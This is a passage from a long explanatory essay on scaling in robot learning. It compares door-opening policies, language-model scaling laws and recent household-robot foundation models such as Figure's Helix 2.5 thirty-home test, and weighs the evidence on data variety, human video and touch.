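3. The simulator repeats the successful sequence with random starting positions, friction, resistance and camera angles, and keeps 200 successful runs.
4. A policy learns to copy these runs, using depth images from two cameras.

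In 169 of 175 attempts (97%), the robot got through the five real doors that the team had copied. Replaying a recorded movement worked only 18% of the time, so the policy was adjusting to small differences between attempts. In simulation, success on the same door rose from 59% with 50 demonstrations to 97% with 200.

The team then took a policy trained on one copied door and tried it on three other doors of similar construction. It succeeded in 25, 31 and 29 of the 35 attempts on each door, or 81% overall. Treating the 105 attempts as independent gives a range of about 72% to 88% for the true rate. But the figure is meant to describe similar doors in general, and the team tested only three. A range based on the differences between those three doors is wider, at about 59% to 100%.

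All the doors were push doors, and the researchers leave pull doors and other handles for later work. They do not specify how similar a door has to be for the same video to work. The method therefore most resembles the practice on each door described earlier, except that the practice happens in a simulator. A new kind of door needs a new video, but nobody has to wait through 25 failed attempts by a robot.

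### Breadth of training and size of training

The three recent systems, with DoorGym for comparison, differ in both the variety and the amount of their training.

| System | Doors in training | Demonstrations | Success in simulation | Real test | Success on real doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urakami and colleagues | random, fixed handles | none | 70% | 1 door, 100 attempts | 59% |
| Xue and colleagues | random, five types | none recorded; the student copied a simulated teacher | 81–86% | unseen doors, number not given | 83% |
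| *MolmoB0T* | doors in about 15,100 simulated environments | 79,000 | 78% | 3 unseen pull doors, 9 attempts | 22% |
| *Video2DoorTraversal* | a copy of one push door | 200 | 97%, on copied doors | 3 similar push doors, 105 attempts | 81% |

MolmoBot had about 400 times as many demonstrations as *Video2DoorTraversal* and did much worse, but the tests were too different to show that dataset size does not matter. MolmoBot's robot had to pull open whatever doors the researchers had found, with faulty hardware, while the robot in *Video2DoorTraversal* pushed doors much like the one it had practised on. A policy trained on one door can do very well on similar doors, so the 81% in *Video2DoorTraversal* is not evidence about doors in general.

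A comparison within one project is more informative. *MolmoB0T* tested the amount and variety of data separately for a simpler task, picking up an object. Real-world success improved as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000. It hardly changed with the number of simulated environments, and adding more kinds of object soon stopped helping. Each result comes from 30 real attempts, so differences smaller than about 20 percentage points are hard to detect.

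This seems to contradict DoorMan, for which visual variety made the difference between 12% and 84%. One likely reason is that MolmoBot used a fixed vision network that had already learned from a very large collection of ordinary pictures. DoorMan's image network trained along with the policy, so more of the visual variety had to come from the simulator. On this view, pretraining on pictures can replace variety in appearance, but not experience of a stiff latch or of pulling a door whose handle is on the right.

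So variety seems to matter most in features that change which movement is correct and that the robot has not met elsewhere. Counting doors or rooms does not measure this. Fifteen thousand environments can contain very few right-hand handles, and DoorGym's random weights did not include an ordinary light door. The picking experiment and the copied doors both show that more data helps within the range the training covers, but none of these results suggests that more data from the same generator would supply the cases it leaves out.

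The generator still depends on an engineer's list of door types. DoorMan's code generates five types, and the robot learns the movements in training instead of following a program written for each type. This saves a great deal of work, because one description of a pull door can produce thousands of them. But the generator can't produce a sliding door until somebody describes one. Li and colleagues came closest to testing a missing type, scoring 75% and 89% on two new categories of object, but only in simulation.

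An experiment could separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of the mix of doors. Researchers would train one policy on 79,000 demonstrations with the present mix, one on the same number with both handle sides equally common, and one on a tenth as many with the balanced mix. They would then test all three on 20 to 30 real doors in different buildings. Based on the figures in *MolmoB0T*, generating each large set would cost one or two thousand dollars, and the code is public. The real-door tests would be the expensive part because they would take far more staff time than the nine attempts made so far.

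## Language models, where scaling up largely delivered

The scaling-up claim has largely come true for *language models*, neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a passage. Between 2019 and 2026, larger networks, more text and more computing power took these models from writing short, often muddled passages to producing new proofs in mathematics. This is the best evidence for the view that robots will get from one door to all doors in the same way.

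### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general argument for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), shortly before the biggest gains. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Built-in knowledge always helps at first, he argued, but later it stops helping and even gets in the way, and researchers who have spent years on it are slow to give it up.

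His first example is chess. Most researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA ran in the 1970s, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others used statistical models and much more computation. The statistical models won, and neural networks with huge training sets later did better still.

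Lighthill observed in 1972 that programs succeeded when their designers put in detailed knowledge, and Sutton would agree that this holds over any short period. The hand-written door programs fit Sutton's account well, since they worked within hours but needed an engineer again for the next door.

The essay's weakness is that it lists only methods that succeeded. The General Problem Solver was a general method too, and a computer a thousand times faster would have let an exhaustive planner handle only two more blocks. So a method has to be general and improve at a useful rate as computation grows, and Sutton gives no way to tell in advance which methods will. Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases, because a computer can simulate them exactly, so there is no sim-to-real gap.

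### Dreyfus loses at chess

Hubert Dreyfus's clearest mistake was also about chess. In 1965 he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Seymour Papert later arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

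Papert rejected this defence in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus had also put chess in a class of activities where significant progress would have to wait for a new kind of computer, and draughts (checkers) in an easier class because a program could calculate enough of the game. Papert replied that the difference was only one of degree. A typical position has about 7 legal moves in draughts and 30 in chess, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 118,000 sequences in draughts and 729 million in chess. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the weak machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do.

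More computation could help a great deal in chess. A million times more computation adds only about four moves to an exhaustive search, much as it lets a planner handle only a few more blocks. But a chess program plays better if it looks four moves further, whereas a planner that runs out of time before it reaches the goal has no plan at all. Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer champion was thirty years too early, but Dreyfus was wrong about whether a digital computer could become champion.

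Papert was no better at forecasting. Henney (2022) recalls in *Scaling False Peaks* that in the 1960s Minsky and Papert proposed a summer project in which undergraduates would connect a camera to a computer and have it identify objects. Getting computers to identify objects took the field decades.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* describes how much a method improves as its resources grow, a measurement that Sutton's essay lacks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

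They scored each model by its *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it one in twenty scores 3.0. Lower is better. The loss followed three simple formulas:

L = (N₀/N)^0.076, L = (D₀/D)^0.095, L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the amount of computation, while N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Each formula holds when the other two resources are not holding the model back. With their value of 8.8 × 10¹³ for N₀, the first formula gives these figures:

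| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

The last two rows go beyond the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

The exponents are small, so small improvements require large increases in scale. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%. Halving the loss would take about 1,500 times as much text or a million times as much computation. But the gains were predictable, so a company could train a series of small models and estimate how good a large one would be before paying to train it. The first-step fallacy relies on a first success at a single size, which is not enough to make such an estimate.

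Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. Scaling up lowered the loss on this text along with the loss on text like the training data, but it stayed higher on the former by a roughly constant amount.

A scaling law is still only a pattern in measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the general form as

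L = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling can get below, and A and α are constants. The slope can change from one range to another, so extrapolation is never guaranteed. Nor does the formula predict which tasks a model will be able to do at a given loss.

So far the loss has kept falling. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for loss on computer code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) read the figures as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped producing gains. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to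 early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Better training methods, not just more computation, probably account for much of the acceleration. If the 2020 exponent applied to these figures, lowering the loss by 0.156 from 0.90 would take about 45 times as much computation, though the exponent for code may be different.

The loss also covers only the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's falling loss curve in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the curve excludes reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Scaling up was therefore the most important part of what happened, but not all of it.

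### What critics said language models would not do

In 2020 two computational linguists argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that listens in on messages between two people and learns to imitate their replies without knowing anything about their world. They also had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and concluded that the problem was beyond it and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. In the same year GPT-3, a larger model also trained only on text, could reliably add two-digit numbers.

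By late 2026 the list of achievements was much longer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest, progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. These models also learn from images and by reinforcement learning, so they are not pure language models in the linguists' sense. Their achievements don't settle the linguists' main question, whether the models understand what they write, but the linguists' example of a task that such models could not do was wrong almost immediately.

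In 2022 Google's AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that had learned 604 tasks, including video games, conversation and controlling a real robot. Its research director Nando de Freitas wrote, "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" But Henney thought that bigger models and more data would probably bring diminishing returns, and that general intelligence might need quite different designs.

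He was right that each improvement takes more resources than the last, as the scaling laws also imply, but he underestimated how valuable the improvements would be. His observation that people learn from far less data, reading and hearing about a billion words in a lifetime, is still true. His view that a method works up to a point and then needs something new fits the addition of reinforcement learning. De Freitas's claim has held up much better for conversation than for robots.

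### Right once and right every time

Language models can now do most tasks that people find easy, but not every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote short questions that people can answer without special knowledge, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of several leading models had got wrong. The final test has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but not the reasoning. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

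The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would give sixteen correct answers in a row, four to each of the four questions in a family. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models on single tries became large on the stricter measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

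GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 97.8% on single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would answer a question correctly sixteen times in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Retrying would not help with those, just as it does not help with a door that a robot always fails to open. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

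A family of questions is like a set of doors of the same type. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. A model that answered one question correctly could therefore still fail on a close variant, and a test of only one version would often have missed the weakness.

The results do not mean that models are less reliable than people. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, even after the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. The test also favours people because it leaves out questions that no model got wrong. But people and models make different mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures.

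For robots, the kind of mistake matters more than the number. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors in visual perception, and the largest group came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. A robot has to judge these correctly to find a door handle. Extra reasoning time did little to help on visual questions. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its score on the strict measure by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

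### Why text was a favourable case

Language was unusually suitable for scaling up, most obviously because people had already produced the data for their own purposes. Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view what a large modern model trains on.

A language model's predictions are also easy to score, because the next word is already in the text. A computer can score billions of them without human help. Later in training, the computer can often check the model's answers by running a program or verifying a proof. By contrast, Google's meeting-room team needed almost a day for each real test of a door policy.

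Mistakes during training are harmless as well. A wrong guess about the next word leads only to a small change in the network's parameters, whereas a robot that makes a mistake can strain its arm, fall over or break the door.

Predicting text covers many tasks at once. The next word may complete a sum, a translation, a recipe or a line of code, so a network that gets better at prediction has to get better at all of these. Pachocki argues that later training methods mostly harness abilities that come from learning to predict text. Learning the motor commands for one lever door teaches a robot much less about drawers or laundry.

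### Could robots follow the same path?

In 2022 a roboticist who had worked on Google's meeting-room robot told a research workshop that he thought almost any learning method would work once the data were large and varied enough. He envied colleagues who were training huge models of text and images while he still used small networks of a seven-year-old design.

He argued that a robot's attempt at a task is also a sequence to predict, with observations alternating with actions. One difference is that a language model's next word appears exactly as generated, while the result of a robot's action depends on the world. This is why small errors compound when a robot copies demonstrations. He recognised this difficulty but considered testing the main bottleneck. If each trial takes about half a minute, ten people can run about 3,000 a day, enough to measure a success rate with a standard error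 of one percentage point. By comparison, a computer can check 150,000 test images in 25 minutes.

His main remedy was to develop the ability to generalise using images and text, where tests are easy to run, and then transfer it to robots. The door experiments suggest that this can work for differences in how doors look, but not for stiff latches or heavy panels.

Goldberg objects that robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, and hardly any such data exists. In August 2025 the largest reported dataset of this kind held about one year of experience. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much data as a language model would be 100,000 years away.

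The figure holds only if people keep collecting data at the same speed. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would reach 100,000 years in about 17 years, and 10,000 robots working day and night would collect that much in ten. Goldberg might not disagree, because he accepts that Sutton will be right in the end and is asking how long it will take. He proposes building useful robots now by combining learning with conventional engineering, and letting them collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted 100 million parcels. But years of experience are a poor measure of variety, and parcel sorting provides little data about doors.

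Other sources could fill part of the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg doubts that software can recover precise hand movements from it soon. He also calls simulation notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Simulation has since done better than this suggests, as DoorMan's results on real doors and MolmoBot's on table-tops show. Goldberg nevertheless repeated the argument in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, January 2026).

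It is also unclear how much robot data a robot needs if it can use knowledge from language models. In *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, Nathan Lambert (2023) expected them to supply basic reasoning, such as how objects relate to each other, but not motor control. He likened putting a robot in a new environment to changing a language model's vocabulary and expecting the scaling laws to hold.

Roboticists debated the question in Atlanta in May 2025, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Russ Tedrake of MIT described robots that learned to core and slice apples. As his team's data grew to cover more tasks, the robots began to recover from errors without being programmed to. Aude Billard of EPFL, a Swiss university, answered that real-world data are scarce and tasks vary without limit, so data without underlying structure could produce brittle systems. Her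 ally Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Even Tedrake thought robots would need both large language models and data about force and touch.

With a scaling law, roboticists could turn an observation like Tedrake's apples into a forecast. Language researchers had scaling curves over many sizes before companies spent heavily on the largest models, while roboticists have only recently begun to measure such curves. Roboticists also have a harder quantity to measure, because a lower error in predicting recorded commands is useful only if the robot then succeeds more often in places it has never been.

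## Robot foundation models tested in unseen homes, 2025–2026

The current scaling-up claim is that one large model, trained on enough varied experience, will let a robot do ordinary chores in any home. Engineers call such a model a *robot foundation model* and intend it to serve many tasks, places or robots. Several groups have measured how these models improve as their training data grows. In September 2026 the humanoid-robot company Figure tested one of these models in thirty homes that had supplied none of its training data, and the model fully completed 56% of the chores it attempted. This is good evidence that varied data helps robots cope with new homes, but much weaker evidence about new chores.

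### How engineers build one

Most of these models take camera images and an instruction in words and produce a short sequence of movements. Engineers call them *vision-language-action models*. Because robot recordings are scarce, the usual recipe begins with recordings of people:

1. Pre-train the model on thousands of hours of people handling things, so that it learns to predict what a hand does next.
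2. Train it further on a smaller set of robot recordings, so that it learns to move the robot's own arms and follow instructions.
3. For a difficult task, add some hours of demonstrations of that task.

Some groups film people with a head-worn camera and use software to estimate where their hands are. This lets people work normally, but the estimates contain errors and human hands differ from robot hands. Other groups use hand-held grippers that record their own movement, like the one that Etukuru and colleagues built from an iPhone. These closely match a robot's gripper but get in the way of natural work.

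*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, uses the gripper method on a much larger scale. Xiaomi's engineers collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. That is over eleven years of experience, compared with about one year in the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025. There was too much material to describe by hand, so a program cut it into equal pieces and an AI model described how the scene changed in each. Xiaomi's model learned which movements lead from one scene to the next. The second training stage used about 10,000 hours, including more than 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots in household settings.

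Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its 2025 model π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots working in real homes, along with data from other robots and the web. Robots running the model could do some household tasks in homes that were not in the training data.

### Places and objects matter more than repetition

The most thorough study of what kind of data helps is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai laboratories. They trained a separate policy for each of four table-top tasks: pouring water into a mug, putting a computer mouse on its mat, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and the team ran more than 15,000 robot trials. Testers scored each step of a task from 0 to 3. To limit bias,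 the team picked at random which policy to run next and used the same starting arrangements for all of them.

Performance in new places with new objects followed a power law,

Y = β × X^(−α),

where Y is the gap between the robot's average score and a perfect score of 1, X is the number of training places, each with its own object, and α and β are constants that the team fitted. For the mouse task, the researchers calculated that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. The policy trained on 32 places scored about 0.93, so α must be roughly 0.5, and halving the gap takes nearly four times as many places.

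Adding demonstrations without adding places or objects helped much less. With 32 places, performance stopped improving at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. In another experiment with 64 objects in 16 places, 800 demonstrations were about as good as 6,400. New places were harder for the robot than new objects. Training on eight objects in a single place was enough to score above 0.8 on unseen objects in that place.

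This agrees with DoorMan's gains from visual variety, but not with MolmoBot's picking tests, in which more simulated environments hardly helped. MolmoBot's pretrained vision network can't fully explain the difference, because the Tsinghua team's network was also pretrained on ordinary pictures and still gained from new places. Another possible reason is that MolmoBot's simulated rooms differed from one another less than real rooms do.

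The team then tested each of the four tasks in eight new places, with five attempts in each. Success rates were 85% for pouring, 92.5% for the mouse, 87.5% for towels and 90% for the charger. The standard deviation between places was 10 to 19 percentage points, and with so few attempts, chance alone would produce 12 to 16 points. So there is no sign of places where a policy always fails, though eight places are too few to rule them out.

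Four people collected all the data for two of the tasks in one afternoon, which is impressive for single, narrow tasks. The researchers did not study whether a robot could do a new task, because they thought this would need data from thousands of tasks.

### Prediction error and success on a robot

Researchers measure progress in two ways. One is to have a model predict the next movements in a recording it did not train on, then compute how far its predictions are from what the person did. This *prediction error* is quick to measure. The other is to run a robot and count its successes, which is slow but measures the result that matters. The Tsinghua team found that prediction error often did not match how well its robots performed, and compounding errors are one likely reason.

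The main scaling studies therefore mean different things by "scaling":

| Study | Training data compared | Prediction error | Performance on a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | 1 to 32 places and objects | often a poor guide to robot performance | rose with places and objects |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | fell steadily | rose steadily |
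| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | one eighth to all of about 20,000 hours of gripper recordings | fell steadily | rose steadily |
| *Motus2* | 2,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | fell steadily | the scaling test measured prediction error |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 0 to 7,831 hours of human video | the scaling test measured success | rose at every step |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | an eightfold range of human video | fell steadily | compared only with and without the video |

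Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study led by the chip company NVIDIA, found that the prediction error L depends on the hours of video D as

L = a − b × ln D.

Each doubling of the amount of video therefore lowers the error by the same amount, 0.69 × b. The formula fit five dataset sizes with an R² of 0.998, but it can't hold indefinitely, because a large enough D would make the error negative. *Motus2* (2026) reports the same kind of straight line for video from pairs of cameras.

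Zheng and colleagues also tested a robot with five-fingered hands on rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, using tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score was 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pre-training video and rose with each increase in hours. Pre-training on the video beat training from scratch on all five tasks. Gary Marcus had asked in 2019 whether OpenAI's cube-solving hand could open bottles. This robot could learn to, but from 25 remote-controlled demonstrations on each of four bottles. Its base and torso stayed fixed, and the testers used an overlaid image to set up each scene in the same way, so the tests measured how well it learned skills, not how well it coped with new places.

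Xiaomi Robotics tested its model in unseen environments with unseen objects. According to the company's web page about the model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), success rose steadily with both the amount of pre-training data and model size, with no sign of levelling off. The prediction-error curves stop at about 20,000 hours, a fifth of the data, because the team lacked the computing resources to go further. Larger models predicted movements better, but adding data helped more.

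*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) gives a cleaner test of how success changes with the amount of data. It compares training with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its human video, keeping everything else fixed, including the number of training steps. Success over four tasks, with 20 trials each, rose with each increase in video. If the video made no difference, the five results would come out in rising order only about once in 120 times.

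### Human video from the target home

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked when a robot can learn from human video what its robot data never covered. They started from Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and added a few hours of human video for each test, mixed equally with recordings of robots doing the most similar task.

| Test | What only the video showed | Hours of video | Score without the video | Score with it |
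|---|---|---|---|---|
| tidying a spice rack | the kitchen | 3 | 32% | 71% |
| tidying a dresser | the bedroom | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 | 53% | 63% |
| packing eggs | sorting them by colour | 5 | 57% | 78% |

The spice rack and dresser scores are success rates, and the egg score is sorting accuracy. Both homes were new to the robot, but somebody had filmed the same chore for three hours in each. This is closer to Xiong and colleagues' hour of practice at each door than to sending a robot into a home its makers know nothing about. Filming is probably easier for the owner than robot practice, though, because it doesn't require a robot to fail at the chore 25 times.

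The human video helped only when the model had already trained on enough varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pre-trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety in their robot recordings. The video did not help models trained on none or a quarter, but it helped a lot at three quarters or more, and recordings from other kinds of robot increased the gain further. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that, on the egg task, adding robot data without human video stopped helping once the model had about 60% of the data. The robot recordings included no egg sorting, so they could not teach the sorting rule, but they did make the model better at learning it from people.

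On the spice rack and the dresser, one part of the model chose the next step in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and a second part turned this into movements. Giving the video to only one part worked less well than giving it to both. When only the first part had it, the arm reached for bottles that were already on the tray. When only the second part had it, the robot got stuck because the first part kept choosing a bottle that the robot had already picked up. This matters for systems in which a general language model plans a chore and calls on ready-made skills, because a better planner will not help much if the skills do not work on the objects in that home.

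### Thirty rented homes

Figure announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026), the company's founder and chief executive, called working in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics and wrote that Figure had rented thirty homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test this. The previous model, Helix 02, could do long, whole-body chores, but it learned from data collected where it would work.

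The pre-training used only Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. In Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company reported more than 16 million videos from people in over 100 countries. From this one pre-trained model, engineers made a separate policy for each of three chores, using task data collected elsewhere. They kept the three policies unchanged in all thirty homes. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean account that reproduces the results from Figure's write-up, explains how the company set up the test:

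- Figure bought or set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand. An AI model and then a person checked that none of them had appeared in the task data.
- The robot used each home's own sofa, bed and folding surface.
- People scattered the toys on floors and furniture, put the towels down crumpled and messed up the bedding, without fixed positions.
- The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.
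- A trial counted only if the robot finished the whole chore. If a person had to step in for safety, it was a failure.

For comparison, Figure trained a second set of policies on the same task data without Index, starting from random values. Both sets had the same design and were tested in blind trials under the same conditions. The last two columns below are calculated from Figure's results, assuming that every item in a chore was equally hard and that failures were independent.

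| Chore | The robot had to handle | Success without Index | Success with Index | Implied success per item, without | Implied success per item, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 81% | 94% |
| Fold towels into a basket | 4 towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% | 89% |
| Make the bed | 2 pillows, 2 duvet corners | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 58% | 91% |
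| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | | |

Figure's text gives 9% for the total without Index, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The difference between the two sets of policies is far too large to be chance, and only the pre-training differed, so the pre-training must have caused the gain.

The rule against partial credit makes the robot look worse and its improvement look larger. Putting away 13 of 14 toys counts as a failure, though most owners would be fairly pleased with that result. Success at tidying rose eightfold, while failures per toy fell only by a factor of three, from about 19% to 6%. Both descriptions are correct, but the sixfold rise in the headlines partly reflects how many steps each chore had.

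The robot was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one of Figure's videos. But it often recovered from mistakes, for example by stepping back after missing an object and trying from another angle. Behaviour cloning lacked this kind of recovery in the early door experiments.

### What the test shows about homes

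Thirty homes is a large test for this field. Google's team had tried its door policy on ten new doors in one office building, and the Tsinghua team had used eight new places per task. Figure's 56% is a fairly precise estimate for homes like these. If all 420 trials were independent, its standard error would be 2.4 percentage points. If the homes' true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be about 4.3 points, which gives a range of roughly 48% to 65%.

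The homes were not a random sample, however. All were in one region of California, and rented homes are probably emptier and tidier than homes that people live in. Figure also chose the toys, towels and bedding, even if the robot had never encountered them. It is fair to conclude that a robot can now do three chores more often than not in unfamiliar furnished homes in that region. That is still much broader than any earlier recorded result for household robots.

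Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the place where it was tested. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate in thirty new homes with half as much task data. If so, most of the remaining failures probably come from the chores and not from unfamiliar rooms, since the policy trained on site failed about as often. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways.

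### What it shows about household tasks

The robot's task data covered all three chores. Figure used "zero-shot" to mean new homes and new objects, which is a reasonable use of the term, but the test provides no direct evidence about whether the robot could do a chore that was not in its task data.

The chores were not entirely new to the pre-trained model either. No test chore made up more than 1.90% of Index, which Figure offers as evidence that the model learned general abilities and did not just practise the test chores. But 1.90% of 16 million videos would be about 300,000, whereas the Tsinghua team needed only 1,600 demonstrations to teach a robot to fold a towel once in new places.

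That team and Figure both tested robots on "folding towels", but Figure's task was plainly harder. The team's robot took the left edge of one towel and folded it to the right, and succeeded 87.5% of the time. Figure's robot had to fold four crumpled towels and put them all in a basket, and succeeded 62% of the time.

Collecting data for each chore may nevertheless be practical. Xiaomi's model learned four new tasks (packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing a box) from an average of under ten hours of robot demonstrations each. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5 trained on the same data. With an average of up to 40 hours per task, Xiaomi's model reached 85%. At ten hours each, a hundred household chores would take 1,000 hours of demonstrations, or about half a year of one person's full-time work. The robot would still fail at a quarter of its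 attempts and would have no demonstrations for chores outside the list, but this is far better than writing a program for each door.

Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, has gone further towards new tasks. It can follow varied instructions in unseen places, including chores with several steps that use kitchen appliances. It also let one robot fold laundry although no training data showed that robot doing so. This transferred a skill between robots, which is different from doing a chore that no robot in the training data had done. π0.7 can also operate an espresso machine without extra training, about as well as specialised policies trained with reinforcement learning.

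Figure's thirty-home test did not include doors. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots running the earlier model opened doors while resetting one bedroom in under two minutes. The company had prepared the location, so the demonstration shows only that the robots can open those doors. It does not show whether pre-training on human video helps them with a stiff latch or a strong closer in somebody else's house.

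### Touch and the right kind of data

Rodney Brooks argued in September 2025 that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity from videos of people. His main reason was that engineers have no way to record and reproduce touch comparable to what they already had for the signals used to train speech recognition, image recognition and language models. People rely on touch far more than they notice. A person with numb fingertips can see a match but takes much longer to pick it up and strike it. On this view, more video would not solve the problem because it would still lack touch data.

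The results are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Zheng and colleagues' robot separated playing cards and used a syringe, which most people would call dexterous. Three cameras filmed its hands, and it did better the more human video it had trained on. Robots can evidently learn something about how to move their fingers from video, even without touch. But this robot also needed up to 100 remote-controlled demonstrations per task, in a scene that hardly changed.

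A narrower version of Brooks's argument still holds. Figure's three chores involve soft or light things, and gripping a towel twice as hard as necessary does not harm it. None of the chores depends on a hidden force, as opening a door does. Force still seems to matter, judging by GPT-6's poor results on the jigsaw task. A good test would repeat Figure's experiment with chores such as opening jars, plugging in appliances and getting through heavy doors. If Index helped as much with these as with towels, Brooks would be wrong about video.

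### Can anything replace robot data?

Sergey Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence and co-wrote its study of human video, doubts that any substitute can replace recordings of real robots. He argued in 2025 that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers help only where they resemble what the robot will see and do. A more capable model is also better at detecting the differences, so it may learn one way of acting for human hands and another for the robot's. Researchers can hide the differences, for instance by masking the hands in the video or making people move like grippers, but this discards information that a capable model could have used. Levine concluded that models first need a large amount of data from real robots doing real work, which human video and other sources can then supplement.

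His own company's results support his conclusion better than his reasoning. As he expected, human video helped only when a model already had a lot of robot training. But the more varied that training was, the more similar the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings became. In these experiments, a stronger model learned what people and robots had in common rather than treating them as more separate.

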